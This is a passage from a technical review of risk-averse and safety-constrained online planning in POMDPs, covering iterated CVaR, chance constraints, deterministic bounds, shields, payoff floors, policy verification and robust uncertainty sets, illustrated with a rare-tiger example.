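Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at each step, which makes the agent more cautious than α suggests. A plan to press on leads to −300 in only one of 100 runs, yet its iterated CVaR at 10% is −300, because over two steps the planner considers only the worst tenth of the worst tenth of outcomes. With a third step, the value could depend on one future in a thousand.

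*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, January 2026) adapts three online planners to this objective. They are sparse sampling, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, a tree search in which every node holds a set of particles and the planner adds new actions and observations gradually. All three replace the average over next beliefs with CVaR. The two tree searches also drop the default policy that usually finishes each simulation, because a CVaR must be computed from all the outcomes so far and, unlike a running average, cannot be updated from each new return alone. The exploration bonus includes a factor of 1/√α, so it grows as the objective becomes more risk-averse.

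For a fixed policy, Pariente and Indelman prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the planner underestimates the cost by at most

γ · ΔR · T_α · √( 5 ln(3(Nᴰ − 1) / (δ(N − 1))) / (αN) )

Here ΔR is the range of one-step costs, N is the number of next beliefs sampled at each step, D is the number of steps, and

T_α = D + (D − 1)/α + (D − 2)/α² + … + 1/α^(D−1)

The powers of 1/α appear because the errors from one level can all fall in the small fraction that CVaR averages at the level above. For three steps, T_α is 6 with α = 1 and 123 with α = 0.1. For ten steps, the same change in α raises it from 55 to about 1.2 billion. With δ = 0.05, no discounting and three steps, reducing the error bound to ΔR takes about 3,700 sampled beliefs per step at α = 1 and about 29 million at α = 0.1. For sparse sampling, which also chooses among actions, the number of actions appears only inside the logarithm.

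These are worst-case figures, and the planners in the experiments used far fewer samples. Each planner had four seconds per step and a horizon of ten steps. In LaserTag, a robot with noisy range sensors chases an opponent. In LightDark, a robot must reach a goal using position readings that are accurate only in some places. The table gives the iterated CVaR of the cost at α = 0.1 over 200 runs, so lower is better.

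| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| Iterated-CVaR POMCPOW | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| Iterated-CVaR PFT-DPW | 16.33 | 18.52 |

Each new planner did better on the objective it was built for, by 17% to 51%. These scores measure the tail only roughly, because the evaluation drew just five next beliefs per step. With α = 0.1, the estimate is the worst of the five, and 59% of the time none of the five comes from the worst tenth.

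Pariente and Indelman make too broad a claim when they write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to develop online planning methods for risk-averse POMDPs. *Simplification for Efficient Decision Making Under Uncertainty with General Distributions* (Zhitnikov, 2024) includes work with Indelman from 2022 that already combined online planning with a risk-aware objective, and online planners with limits on risk also existed. Marecki and Varakantham studied risk-sensitive POMDPs in 2010, and Ahmadi and colleagues studied iterated objectives in 2020. The narrower claim, to the first finite-time guarantees for sparse sampling with iterated CVaR, is more plausible.

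### When caution opens the door

Iterated CVaR can give too little weight to a danger that is already present but hidden. Its formula gives extra weight to bad outcomes only across what the agent might observe next. The immediate reward is an ordinary average over the belief, so opening the right door at the start is worth −90.1 for every α.

In the rare-tiger problem this discourages listening. Suppose α is 5% and the agent must eventually open a door. If it listens, a sound from the right has a probability of 0.157, so the worst 5% of outcomes all have that sound. The chance of a tiger on the right is then 5.4%, and opening the left door is worth −94. Listening again is worth at most −91.1, because a sound from the left would only return the agent to its starting belief, minus the point lost by listening. Listening at the start is therefore worth at most −92.1, which is less than the −90.1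 for opening the right door at once. The agent opens the right door and meets the tiger in one run out of a hundred. An agent that maximises the expected return keeps listening until it has a lead of three.

In September 2026, Pariente and Indelman, in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, addressed this gap. They apply CVaR to the hidden state at each step and take an ordinary average over future observations:

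Q(b, a) = CVaR_α[ R(s, a) ] + γ · E[ V(b′) ]

where s follows the current belief b. Opening the right door at the start is now worth −1,992, while listening still loses only one point. With α = 5%, the agent waits until left sounds lead by five.

This objective is easy to add to existing planners because only the immediate reward is calculated differently. It also avoids the powers of 1/α. For three steps, the theorem for a fixed policy requires about 270 sampled beliefs per step to bring the error below the one-step range, whatever α is. But that guarantee takes the particle set as given, and a separate bound on the difference between the particles and the true belief grows with 1/α. If the filter has lost every particle with the tiger behind the chosen door, the CVaR over the remaining particles is +10.

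Pariente and Indelman tested the method on four tasks with 500 runs each, 200 particles and α = 0.1. Their version of LaserTag adds danger areas that give a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, so the expected reward is zero. In PushPOMDP, a robot must push an object past an obstacle, and in PacMan, the agent avoids two ghosts. Each cell below gives the average return, then the mean return of the worst 10% of runs.

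| Task | POMCPOW | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | −104.1 / −451.9 | −21.1 / −76.6 | −23.3 / −86.2 |
| PushPOMDP | −12.2 / −44.9 | −12.5 / −33.1 | −13.9 / −22.4 |
| LaserTag | −1.0 / −83.2 | −5.5 / −11.4 | −4.3 / −11.5 |
| PacMan | −9.6 / −67.6 | −6.3 / −41.6 | −14.5 / −45.5 |

Both cautious versions of POMCPOW improved the worst runs in every task. The paper reports that the new method had the best tail results in all four tasks, but in its figures iterated CVaR is slightly ahead in three of them. The figures don't include confidence intervals. In LaserTag, POMCPOW spent an average of 4.03 steps per run in danger areas, compared with 0.04 for the new method. In PushPOMDP, the new method reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal fell from 64% to 33%, because the route to the goal passes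 close to the obstacle.

The paper's main score, a sum of CVaR costs, is computed from the planner's own particles, so it would not reflect a danger that the particles had lost. The numbers of collisions and steps in danger areas are more convincing. The dangers were also easy to sample, because contact led to a penalty 10% or 20% of the time. These tests therefore show the effect of caution when the danger is known, but provide no evidence about disasters too rare to appear in the sample.

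### Limits on the probability of failure

A designer may find it easier to say how often a disaster may happen than how bad it is. Chance-constrained planning maximises the expected return subject to a limit on the probability of failure:

maximise E[G(π)] subject to Pr(failure under π) ≤ Δ

Suppose the designer removes the penalty for the right-hand tiger and sets Δ at 1 in 1,000. Among the listening rules considered earlier, the agent would wait for a lead of two, which has a failure probability of 1 in 3,200. It would not wait for a lead of three, because risk below the limit has no effect on its objective. A lead of three was better when the penalty of 10,000 was in place.

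Cost-constrained POMCP (CC-POMCP), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, enforces a related limit on expected cost during tree search. If a failure ends the run and has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of failure. The planner subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the estimated expected cost exceeds the limit, so in effect it searches for a suitable penalty.

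ConstrainedZero (Moss and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the belief and uses the estimate to choose actions during the search. It also adjusts the failure threshold as the search proceeds. Like a learned proposal, the network will underestimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in its training runs.

A limit on the overall probability can permit a large risk in some situations. In the building with the alarm, pressing on ends in −300 in 1% of all runs, so it satisfies a limit of 1%, although the risk after an alarm is 10%. An agent that applied the same limit again after the alarm would have to retreat, which is the same inconsistency as with CVaR. Zhitnikov and Indelman developed a probabilistic constraint on the agent's beliefs, which they use both for safety and to decide when a robot should stop exploring. It can require,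 for example, that in nearly all sequences of observations the agent's belief gives a high enough probability of being safe. A plan to press on after an alarm would fail such a test.

All these methods need an estimate of the probability of failure, and an estimate of zero satisfies any limit. After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, the risk of opening the right door is still above a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the planner accepts the action whenever none of its sampled scenarios has the tiger behind that door. Tightening the limit to one in a million doesn't change this. A planner that compared an upper confidence bound on the risk with the limit would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure to accept an action under a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about three million under a limit of one in a million. Requirements that must hold with certainty need a different kind of check.

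### Whether to want more caution than the average

An agent that maximises expected return already counts the disaster's full penalty. If the penalty of 10,000 includes all the harm of meeting the tiger, adding risk aversion counts some of that harm twice. The agent that uses CVaR of the immediate cost at 5% waits for a lead of five instead of three. This adds about 2.9 points of listening losses and reduces expected disaster losses by about 0.5, so the expected return falls from 5.1 to 2.8.

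Defenders of risk aversion reply that a disaster can be irreversible. An average is a good guide for someone who faces the same choice many times, but an agent killed by the tiger cannot recover the loss in later runs. This is a good reason for caution, but it can also be a reason to increase the penalty. If the agent would otherwise face the problem another 10,000 times and gain about 5.1 each time, its death forfeits about 51,000 points. An agent that maximises the expected return waits for a lead of four when that loss is added to the penalty.

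Uncertainty about the penalty has a similar effect. If the penalty is equally likely to be 10,000 or 1,000,000, its average is 505,000, and the best rule is to wait for a lead of five, as with the 5% CVaR. Designers often can't name such numbers. A failure limit or a value of α may be easier to agree on, even though each implies some penalty for the disaster.

The remaining argument for caution is that the planner's estimates are wrong. In LightDark, POMCPOW averaged −104.1, while both cautious versions averaged above −24. A planner that maximised the expected return could not average less than another policy for the same task, so POMCPOW was far from doing so. Caution may have compensated for errors in its search. Part of the gap may come from the settings, which Pariente and Indelman tuned for every planner to reduce the CVaR cost instead of the average cost.

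The same experiments show that risk aversion can greatly reduce the average return even when it barely improves the worst outcomes. In PacMan, applying CVaR to the immediate cost lowered the average return of PFT-DPW from −5.2 to −14.3, while the mean of the worst 10% of runs improved only from −43.0 to −42.7.

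## Bounds and action filters that account for futures not sampled

Giving extra weight to the worst sampled outcomes does nothing about outcomes that are missing from the sample. If the model gives explicit probabilities, however, the planner can calculate how much probability its samples left out and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose the agent in the rare-tiger problem has heard one sound from the left, and its planner has examined only futures with the tiger on the left. Those futures have a total probability of 0.99822, which leaves 0.00178 unaccounted for. If the remainder brings the worst return of −10,000, opening the right door is worth

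0.99822 × 10 + 0.00178 × (−10,000) ≈ −7.8

An average over the same futures would give +10. The true value cannot be lower than −7.8, and here it equals −7.8 because the missing future is the worst one. The planner computes this bound without simulating a tiger on the right. The intervals based on the range of returns hold with a chosen confidence, but this bound is certain if the belief and the model are correct.

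### Bounds from a partly built tree

Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, apply this idea to tree search, extending their own conference paper from 2023. Their planner multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probabilities of every later transition and observation, which gives the exact probability of each simulated future. It counts each distinct future once, however often it draws it. The lower bound on a policy's value is

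L = R_tree + Σₜ mₜ · V_min(t)

R_tree is the sum of the rewards in the tree, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. mₜ is the probability that a future leaves the tree at step t, and V_min(t) is the lowest total reward possible from that step onwards. The upper bound U is the same except that it replaces V_min(t) with V_max(t), the highest possible total.

After each simulation, the planner updates both bounds from the end of the simulated path back to the root, setting each bound at every history to its highest value among the actions. The best achievable return must lie between the two bounds at the root. These bounds hold no matter how the planner chooses which futures to simulate, so it can deliberately look for dangerous ones without using importance weights to correct for that choice.

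If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the planner can discard it for good. When only one action remains, it is optimal and the search can stop. If time runs out first, the planner takes the action with the highest lower bound. After one sound from the left, if the planner has examined only the state with the tiger on the left, the bounds are as follows.

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
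|---|---|---|
| Open the right door | −7.8 | +10 |
| Listen again, then open the right door | −8.8 | +9 |
| Open the left door | −117.6 | −99.8 |

The planner can already rule out opening the left door. If it has to act now, it opens the right door, as it would if it ignored the missing probability, because the missing state reduces all three lower bounds by the same 17.8 points and leaves their order unchanged. The overlap between the bounds for listening and opening the right door shows only that the search is unfinished.

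Once the planner examines the case where the tiger is on the right, both bounds for the right door become −7.8. If it also examines up to two more sounds, which gives at most eight combinations of tiger position and sounds, the lower bound for listening rises to about +1.4. The planner can then discard the right door and stop searching, even though it does not yet know the exact value of listening.

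Barenboim and Indelman also use the bounds to decide where to search next. They choose the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation with the widest gap between its bounds, and then the state with the most unexplored probability. They prove that this search finds the optimal action after a finite number of simulations.

### The penalty for unexplored probability

This caution becomes very restrictive when the tree is large. If 1% of the probability is missing anywhere in the tree, the lower bound falls by about 100 points. If a plan returns 10 in every possible future but the search leaves 1% of the probability unexamined, the plan's lower bound is −90.1. Opening the right door with no evidence has the same value, even though it meets the tiger once in a hundred runs and the first plan is harmless. A search that covers 99.9% of the probability at each of ten steps leaves about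 1% unexamined.

The lower bound also depends on the number of possible futures. With 50 equally likely observations at each of three steps, there are 125,000 futures, and 500 simulations cover at most 0.4% of them. If all 500 return 10, the lower bound is about −9,960. For the same sample, the kl inequality gives −50 regardless of the number of futures, because it allows a 5% chance of error.

Better limits on possible returns can tighten the bounds. In their experiments, Barenboim and Indelman set these limits by multiplying the largest one-step reward by the number of steps left. With five steps left in the rare-tiger problem, this method would put the worst return at −50,000 and lower the bound for the right door to about −79, even though the game ends when the agent opens a door. A designer who knows which positions can no longer lead to a collision could assume a much smaller worst-case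 loss there.

The method applies only to problems with discrete states, actions and observations, and the planner needs explicit probabilities for all of them. It also needs an accurate belief. If a particle filter has no particles left with the tiger on the right, the probabilities of the remaining particles still add up to 1, so the planner detects no missing probability and values opening the right door at +10.

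Barenboim and Indelman tested two versions of POMCP with these bounds. One uses the bounds only to choose the final action, while the other also uses them to guide the search. The table gives average total rewards, so higher is better.

| Task and number of steps | POMCP | Bounds choose the action | Bounds also guide the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 5 | 2.18 | 3.01 | – |
| Laser Tag, 5 | −3.92 | −3.97 | – |
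| Baby, 5 | −5.39 | −4.48 | – |
| Tiger, 15 | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| RockSample, 15 | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Navigation, 15 | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |
| Baby, 15 | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |

In the Baby task, a caregiver has to infer from crying whether a baby needs food or a clean nappy. The bounds helped most in small problems. They did not improve performance in Laser Tag, which has about 1.5 million possible observations, and they did worse than ordinary POMCP in the navigation task. Barenboim and Indelman attribute the navigation result to the cautious search, which considers best and worst cases and may not find a good plan in the time available. None of these standard test problems had a rare, enormous penalty, so the results give little evidence of how the bounds would perform in a problem that does.

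### Removing actions that could be unsafe

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives POMCP a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the planner can choose them. The safety requirement is that the agent reaches a goal with probability one and enters an unsafe state with probability zero.

Whether an agent can meet this requirement depends on its belief support, the set of states to which its belief gives positive probability. An action that could lead from any of these states to an unsafe one has a positive probability of failure and so breaks the requirement, even if the starting state has a probability of only one in a million. The planner therefore only needs to know that a disaster is possible, whereas an average over samples gives a rare disaster little weight and may miss it entirely.

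Sheng and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid of 36 cells. Each move takes the robot to the next cell with probability 0.8 and one cell too far with probability 0.2. The robot is in either the second or the third cell of the top row, and an obstacle is in the fifth. From the third cell, a move east could overshoot into the obstacle, so the shield removes that move even if the robot is almost certainly in the second cell.

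A cell can be safe now and still have no safe way out, so looking one step ahead is not enough. Before planning starts, the program computes a winning region, a collection of belief supports from which some policy is certain to meet the whole requirement. During planning, the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is in the winning region.

This computation can be very large. The smallest model in the experiments has 37 states, which gives up to 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, sets of states, though the observations rule out most of them. Sheng and colleagues use an existing method that turns the search into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formulas.

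They also divide large problems into smaller ones, such as the rooms of a building. The program starts with the room that contains the goal and works backwards, treating safe entrances to a solved room as goals for its neighbours. This can exclude safe positions. In one example, the only safe route from a cell leads back through the previous room before reaching the goal. The full computation finds this route, but the room-by-room version rejects the cell.

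The shield can act at two points in the search. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions at the root, before the simulations begin. On-the-fly backtracking also removes actions at later histories when a simulation shows that they could lead out of the winning region. With prior pruning alone, the agent's next action is safe, but the planner may choose it based on later actions that the shield will not allow.

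The experiments used 40,000 simulations per decision and 10,000 particles for the starting belief. The table gives some results for the room-by-room shields, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Return without a shield | Unsafe visits without a shield | Return, shield at the root | Return, shield throughout the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 by 9 grid | 974.0 | 1.9 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling, 12 by 12 grid | −199.0 | 192.1 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
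| Rocks, 8 by 8 grid | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks, 9 by 9 grid | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. In the refuelling task, the shield greatly improved the return, probably because it stopped the robot from running out of energy. In the largest rocks task, which has 1.2 million states, the shielded agent's return was about half that of the unshielded one. The shields added little to the planning time. Most winning regions took a few seconds to compute, but the undivided computation reached its one-hour limit on three of the nine models.

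Zero failures in ten runs is, on its own, compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the main support for the shield is the proof. The comparison also put unshielded POMCP at a disadvantage. The penalty for hitting an obstacle was only 5, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1,000, so the planner had little incentive to avoid collisions.

### Keeping track of every possible state

The proof requires the complete belief support, but the shielded planner checks actions with particles. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may miss unsafe states, and they rely on having enough of them. With 500 particles after one left sound, there is a 41% chance that none has the tiger on the right, in which case the shield would let the agent open the right-hand door.

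Sampling can miss rare transitions in the same way. If the planner tests an action by simulating it once from each of 10,000 particles, and the brakes fail with probability 0.00001, there is a 90% chance that no simulation includes a failure.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) avoids this by calculating the support exactly from the history. After each action and observation, the program lists every state that the action could reach from any state in the previous support, then keeps those that could produce the observation. This requires a list of possible transitions and observations, but no sampling. POMCP still uses particles to estimate returns, but each history in its tree also stores the complete set of possible states.

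An exact support can be much simpler to maintain than an exact belief, though in a large model it may contain many states. When the hidden state never changes, a state leaves the support only after an observation that could not occur in that state. In the rare-tiger problem, both sounds are possible wherever the tiger is, so listening never removes the state with the tiger on the right. If meeting either tiger is unsafe, the shield never lets the agent open a door, even after a hundred left sounds.

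If only the tiger on the right counts as unsafe, the shield always allows the left door and never the right one. Listening is then useless, and the agent's best option is to open the left door at once, for an expected return of −98.9. The rule that waits for a lead of three earns 5.1 and meets the tiger on the right once in 18,000 runs. The shield therefore lowers the expected return by 104 points to remove a risk that accounts for about half a point of expected loss. Such a requirement makes sense when the agent has a sensor that can rule out the danger completely, or a route that avoids it.

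A shield corrects the hindsight planner's mistake in the room where the agent must open a door without listening. If either tiger counts as unsafe and taking the sure 5 counts as reaching the goal, entering the room leads to a support from which no action is safe. The shield therefore blocks entry, and the agent takes the 5 even though the planner's estimate for the room is +10.

### A floor under the worst return

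A shield requires a list of unsafe states, but sometimes the designer cares about the total return. In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues study guaranteed payoff optimisation, which maximises the expected return among policies whose return can never fall below a chosen minimum.

Their example is a mining robot that faces one of two types of ore, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Mining the ore is worth 100, and each step of delay halves the reward. A specialised tool works immediately on the right type but causes a permanent failure on the other. A safe tool succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot can also spend a step on a sensor that identifies the ore with certainty.

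| Plan | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for the likelier ore | 45 | 0 |
| Use the sensor first | 25 | 25 |
| Try the safe tool twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |

With a floor of 5, the robot should try the safe tool twice before it uses the sensor. If the floor were 10, it could try the tool only once, and its expected return would be 35.

To enforce the floor, the planner tracks how much return it still needs. It allows an action only if the immediate reward plus the discounted return it can guarantee afterwards is at least this amount. With a floor of 6.25, for example, a failed try with the safe tool raises the amount needed to 12.5, because each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The robot can still guarantee 12.5 if it tries the tool again, so the rule allows a second try. (Chatterjee and colleagues write that only the sensor is allowed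 at this point, which conflicts with their formula.) After a second failure, the amount needed is 25, and the robot has to use the sensor.

The guaranteed return depends only on the belief support, so the program can calculate it before the agent starts. For a support B, it is

x(B) = max over actions of { min over observations of [ r(B, a) + γ · x(B′) ] }

where r(B, a) is the immediate reward and B′ is the support after the observation. This treats chance as an opponent that always chooses the worst possible observation. POMCP then maximises the expected return using only the allowed actions.

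The exact calculation assumes that the agent can observe its rewards as it earns them. Without that assumption, the calculation is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In that case, the planner can use a lower estimate of the guaranteed return, which still prevents the return from falling below the floor but may rule out some good actions.

A floor on the return can reduce the expected return as much as a shield does. If the agent in the rare-tiger problem must open a door and its return may never fall below −1,000, it can never open the right door. It again opens the left door, for an expected return of −98.9.

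### Learning a policy from samples, then checking it

Many designers would accept a small risk, such as a 1% chance of ever entering a bad state. But *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy stays safe forever with a probability above a given threshold. An algorithm can determine whether some policy meets the stricter requirement of a shield, which is safety with probability one.

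Chakraborty and colleagues work within this limit by proposing a policy and then checking it. Checking is much easier than searching if the policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and observation determine the next action and the next memory state. Once the controller fixes every action, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, so a program called a model checker can calculate the probability of failure in polynomial time. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller does too.

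In the rare-tiger problem, a controller for the lead-of-three rule needs to store only the current lead. A model checker would calculate the controller's risk of 1 in 18,000 directly from the model. Plain sampling would need about 1.8 million runs to estimate that risk with a typical relative error of 10%.

Their method, CPLUS, combines DESPOT with a model checker called Storm.

1. Ask DESPOT which action to take after a selection of histories.
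2. Build a small controller that agrees with the answers and generalises to other histories.
3. Have Storm calculate the controller's probability of staying safe.
4. If that probability is above the threshold, return the controller.
5. Otherwise, take the failing paths that Storm finds, look for a history where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, and use it to improve the controller.

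In a small example, a robot has to stay on a grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right and leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.66, so Storm rejects it. The second moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells, and it passes.

If DESPOT misses a rare failure in its samples, it may recommend a dangerous action, but a controller that copies the action will fail the check if the resulting risk is too high. Sampling errors therefore cannot make CPLUS approve an unsafe policy, though they can prevent it from finding a policy. CPLUS reports failure if the controller is unsafe and agrees with DESPOT along all the failing paths. It may also run forever. Chakraborty and colleagues guarantee that it finishes with a safe controller when DESPOT's choices form a finite-memory policy that is safe enough.

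DESPOT discounts future penalties, so it may give poor advice about distant dangers. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, a failure 50 steps away counts for less than 8% of an immediate one. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may be more sensitive to this choice.

CPLUS had ten minutes per problem. On random grids with hidden holes, it met a safety threshold of 0.2 in all 20 cases, but a threshold of 0.5 in only 8. PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers with increasing amounts of memory, met the higher threshold in 19 cases, because one memory state was usually enough. CPLUS did better when the task needed more memory. In a corridor where a robot must move right 50 times and then down, it found a controller with 53 memory states in about 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none.

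The highest threshold in these tests was 0.99, which still permits failure in one run out of a hundred. Storm could check a much stricter requirement just as exactly, but DESPOT would have to propose actions that avoid dangers it rarely samples.

Zhou and colleagues instead search for the highest probability of success they can prove. They study tasks that may never end, such as repeatedly visiting a place while avoiding traps. For these tasks, even whether any policy has a positive chance of success is undecidable, but whether a policy can be certain to succeed is decidable. Their program first finds supports from which a policy is certain to succeed. It then rewards POMCP for reaching beliefs that give a high probability to one of these supports.

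In one example, the agent reaches a belief that assigns probability 0.8 to a state from which it can always succeed and 0.2 to an unsafe state. It switches to the verified policy for the good state, which gives it at least an 80% chance of success. If two states each allow certain success but require different actions, the program counts only the more likely one, since the agent can't tell which policy to follow. This avoids the strategy fusion seen in bridge programs. An earlier method that treated the state as visible reported a success probability of 1 on the same example, but its policy never succeeded.

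The proven probability can be far below the best achievable one. On a 120 by 120 grid, the planner found a probability of 0.058 for visiting a goal repeatedly without meeting a trap, but 0.000 for reaching the same goal once without meeting a trap, even though the second task can't be harder than the first. Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the second task's larger model, which needs more simulations and a deeper search.

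### Comparing the guarantees

All of these guarantees are only as good as the model they apply to. They differ in how much of the model they need and in what the agent has to give up.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic bounds | Explicit probabilities, discrete states and observations, an accurate belief | A range that contains the best achievable return | Good plans look bad while some of their futures are unexamined |
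| Shield | A list of what is possible and a precomputed winning region | No unsafe state, and certain arrival at the goal | Any action with a possible failure, however unlikely |
| Guaranteed payoff | A list of what is possible, and the rewards | A return that never falls below the floor | Any plan that might fall below the floor |
| CPLUS | Explicit probabilities and time before deployment | A probability of safety above the threshold | It may find no policy, and it does not maximise ordinary rewards |
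| Rewards for provable success | Supports with certain success and accurate belief probabilities | A minimum probability of completing the task | Chances of success that it cannot prove count for nothing |

If some risk is acceptable and the problem is small, the deterministic bounds and CPLUS suit rare disasters better than a shield, because they account for how unlikely the disaster is. A shield needs less information, which helps when the designer knows a failure is possible but cannot estimate its probability.

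### When no action passes

An exact shield always allows at least one action if the agent starts in the winning region and the model is correct, since every support in that region has an action that keeps the agent inside it. A filter that enforces a payoff floor also always allows an action if the agent can guarantee that floor from the start. But the agent may start outside the region, as it does in the rare-tiger problem when both tigers count as unsafe, or the computation may run out of time. Filters that compare an upper confidence bound on the risk with a limit can also reject every action if the planner has drawn too few scenarios.

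The system then needs a fallback. Handing control back to the unfiltered planner removes the protection just when the agent is in trouble. A fixed action such as braking or waiting is often better, but it has to be safe in the situation where the agent uses it. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. The agent can also end up waiting forever. In the rare-tiger problem, listening is always harmless, but it loses a point each time and never makes opening a door acceptable to the shield.

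The fallback could also take the least bad action, but the designer must decide how to measure that. After two left sounds, the agent would meet a tiger with probability 0.9997 behind the left door and 0.000314 behind the right. A fallback that minimises the probability of meeting a tiger would open the right door, while one that minimises the worst possible loss would open the left and almost certainly lose 100. Maximising the expected return also favours the right door, which has a value of +6.9. After only one left sound, however, the right door's value is −7.8 and listening again would be better.

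A planner is safer if it secures a fallback before the agent needs one. It can allow an action only if a verified fallback will still work afterwards, whatever the agent observes. For example, a vehicle could drive only as fast as lets it stop within the distance it can see. Once the agent of Zhou and colleagues reaches a support from which success is certain, it has such a fallback policy and can stop searching and switch to it at any time. CPLUS checks for a safe controller before deployment, so if it finds none, the designers can still change the task or the equipment.

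## When the disaster is missing from the model itself

Suppose the designer of the rare-tiger simulator wrongly assumes that the tiger is always behind the left door, although it is behind the right one 1% of the time. Every simulation of opening the right door then returns +10, while the true expected return is still −90.1. The planner's estimate has no sampling error, because +10 is the correct value under its model.

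A planner with the correct simulator can also arrive at +10 if its scenarios happen to omit the tiger. Nobody could tell from the sample alone which planner produced it, but the remedies from the earlier sections help only the one with the correct simulator.

| Remedy | The model gives the right-hand tiger probability 0.01 | The model gives it probability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| More scenarios | The tiger soon appears | The average stays at +10 |
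| Importance sampling | The tiger appears often, with a small weight | The tiger's weight is 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1,992 | +10 |
| Deterministic bounds | Unexamined probability counts as a disaster | No probability remains to examine |
| Shield | Blocks the right door | Allows the right door |

A model can also include the disaster but understate its probability. If it uses 0.0001 instead of 0.01, opening the right door appears to be worth +9. A shield would still block that action, because it works even when the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model's list of outcomes is complete.

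Observations may reveal that the model is wrong. If the tiger were always on the left, hearing it on the right six times in a row would happen about once in 88,000 attempts. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a tiger on the right if the model sets it to zero, but a separate check on how well the model predicts the sounds could stop the agent, provided the warning comes before the disaster.

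### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of models, called an uncertainty set, and chooses the policy whose expected return is highest under the worst model in the set:

max over π of { min over P in the set of V_π(P) }

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the result is a lower bound on the true value. This holds only if the set contains the true model.

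If the designer of the faulty simulator allows the chance of a right-hand tiger to be anything from 0 to 0.01, the worst case for each listening rule is 0.01. The agent then waits for a lead of three, as it would with the correct model. The method works well here because the designer thought of the tiger and had a good upper limit for its probability.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example that shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set matters. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action reverses these probabilities. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, either action alone may always lead to the bad state, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time.

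Many practical methods assume a rectangular set, in which the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. This lets a planner work backwards one step at a time. In the example, however, a rectangular set also includes a model in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the coin toss no longer guarantees any chance of avoiding it.

### Which sets can add a new disaster

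A common way to define the set is to start from a nominal model, the designer's best estimate, and include every model within a certain distance of it. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the general formula for a φ-divergence, a family of such distances:

I(q, p) = Σᵢ pᵢ · φ(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here p is the nominal distribution, q is an alternative, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. If pᵢ is zero, the ith term becomes qᵢ times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows.

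This limit determines whether the set can contain an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1, and φ(t)/t grows without bound. Giving a new outcome any positive probability therefore makes the divergence infinite, so no finite radius can include it. For total variation, φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 and the limit is 1/2. The distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a radius of 0.001 allows a new outcome with probability 0.001.

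The table shows the worst expected return of opening the right door under each kind of set, with a radius of 0.001.

| Nominal chance of the tiger | Worst chance, KL | Return, KL | Worst chance, total variation | Return, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000314 | 0.0014 | −4.0 | 0.0013 | −3.2 |
| One in a million | 0.00023 | +7.7 | 0.0010 | −0.02 |
| One in a trillion | 0.00006 | +9.4 | 0.0010 | −0.01 |
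| 0 | 0 | +10 | 0.0010 | −0.01 |

When the nominal chance of disaster is zero, the worst case in the total-variation set moves 0.001 of probability from a return of 10 to a return of −10,000, which lowers the expected return by about 10. The worst case in the KL set leaves the expected return at 10. A designer could give every disaster a tiny nominal probability so that a KL set includes it, but the protection would then depend on whether the designer arbitrarily chose one in a million or one in a trillion.

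According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), KL is the most common φ-divergence in robust planning, and its use dates back to two founding papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. But the order of the two distributions matters. If the designer measures the divergence of the nominal model from the alternative, instead of the reverse, a new outcome with probability 0.001 adds only about 0.001 to the divergence.

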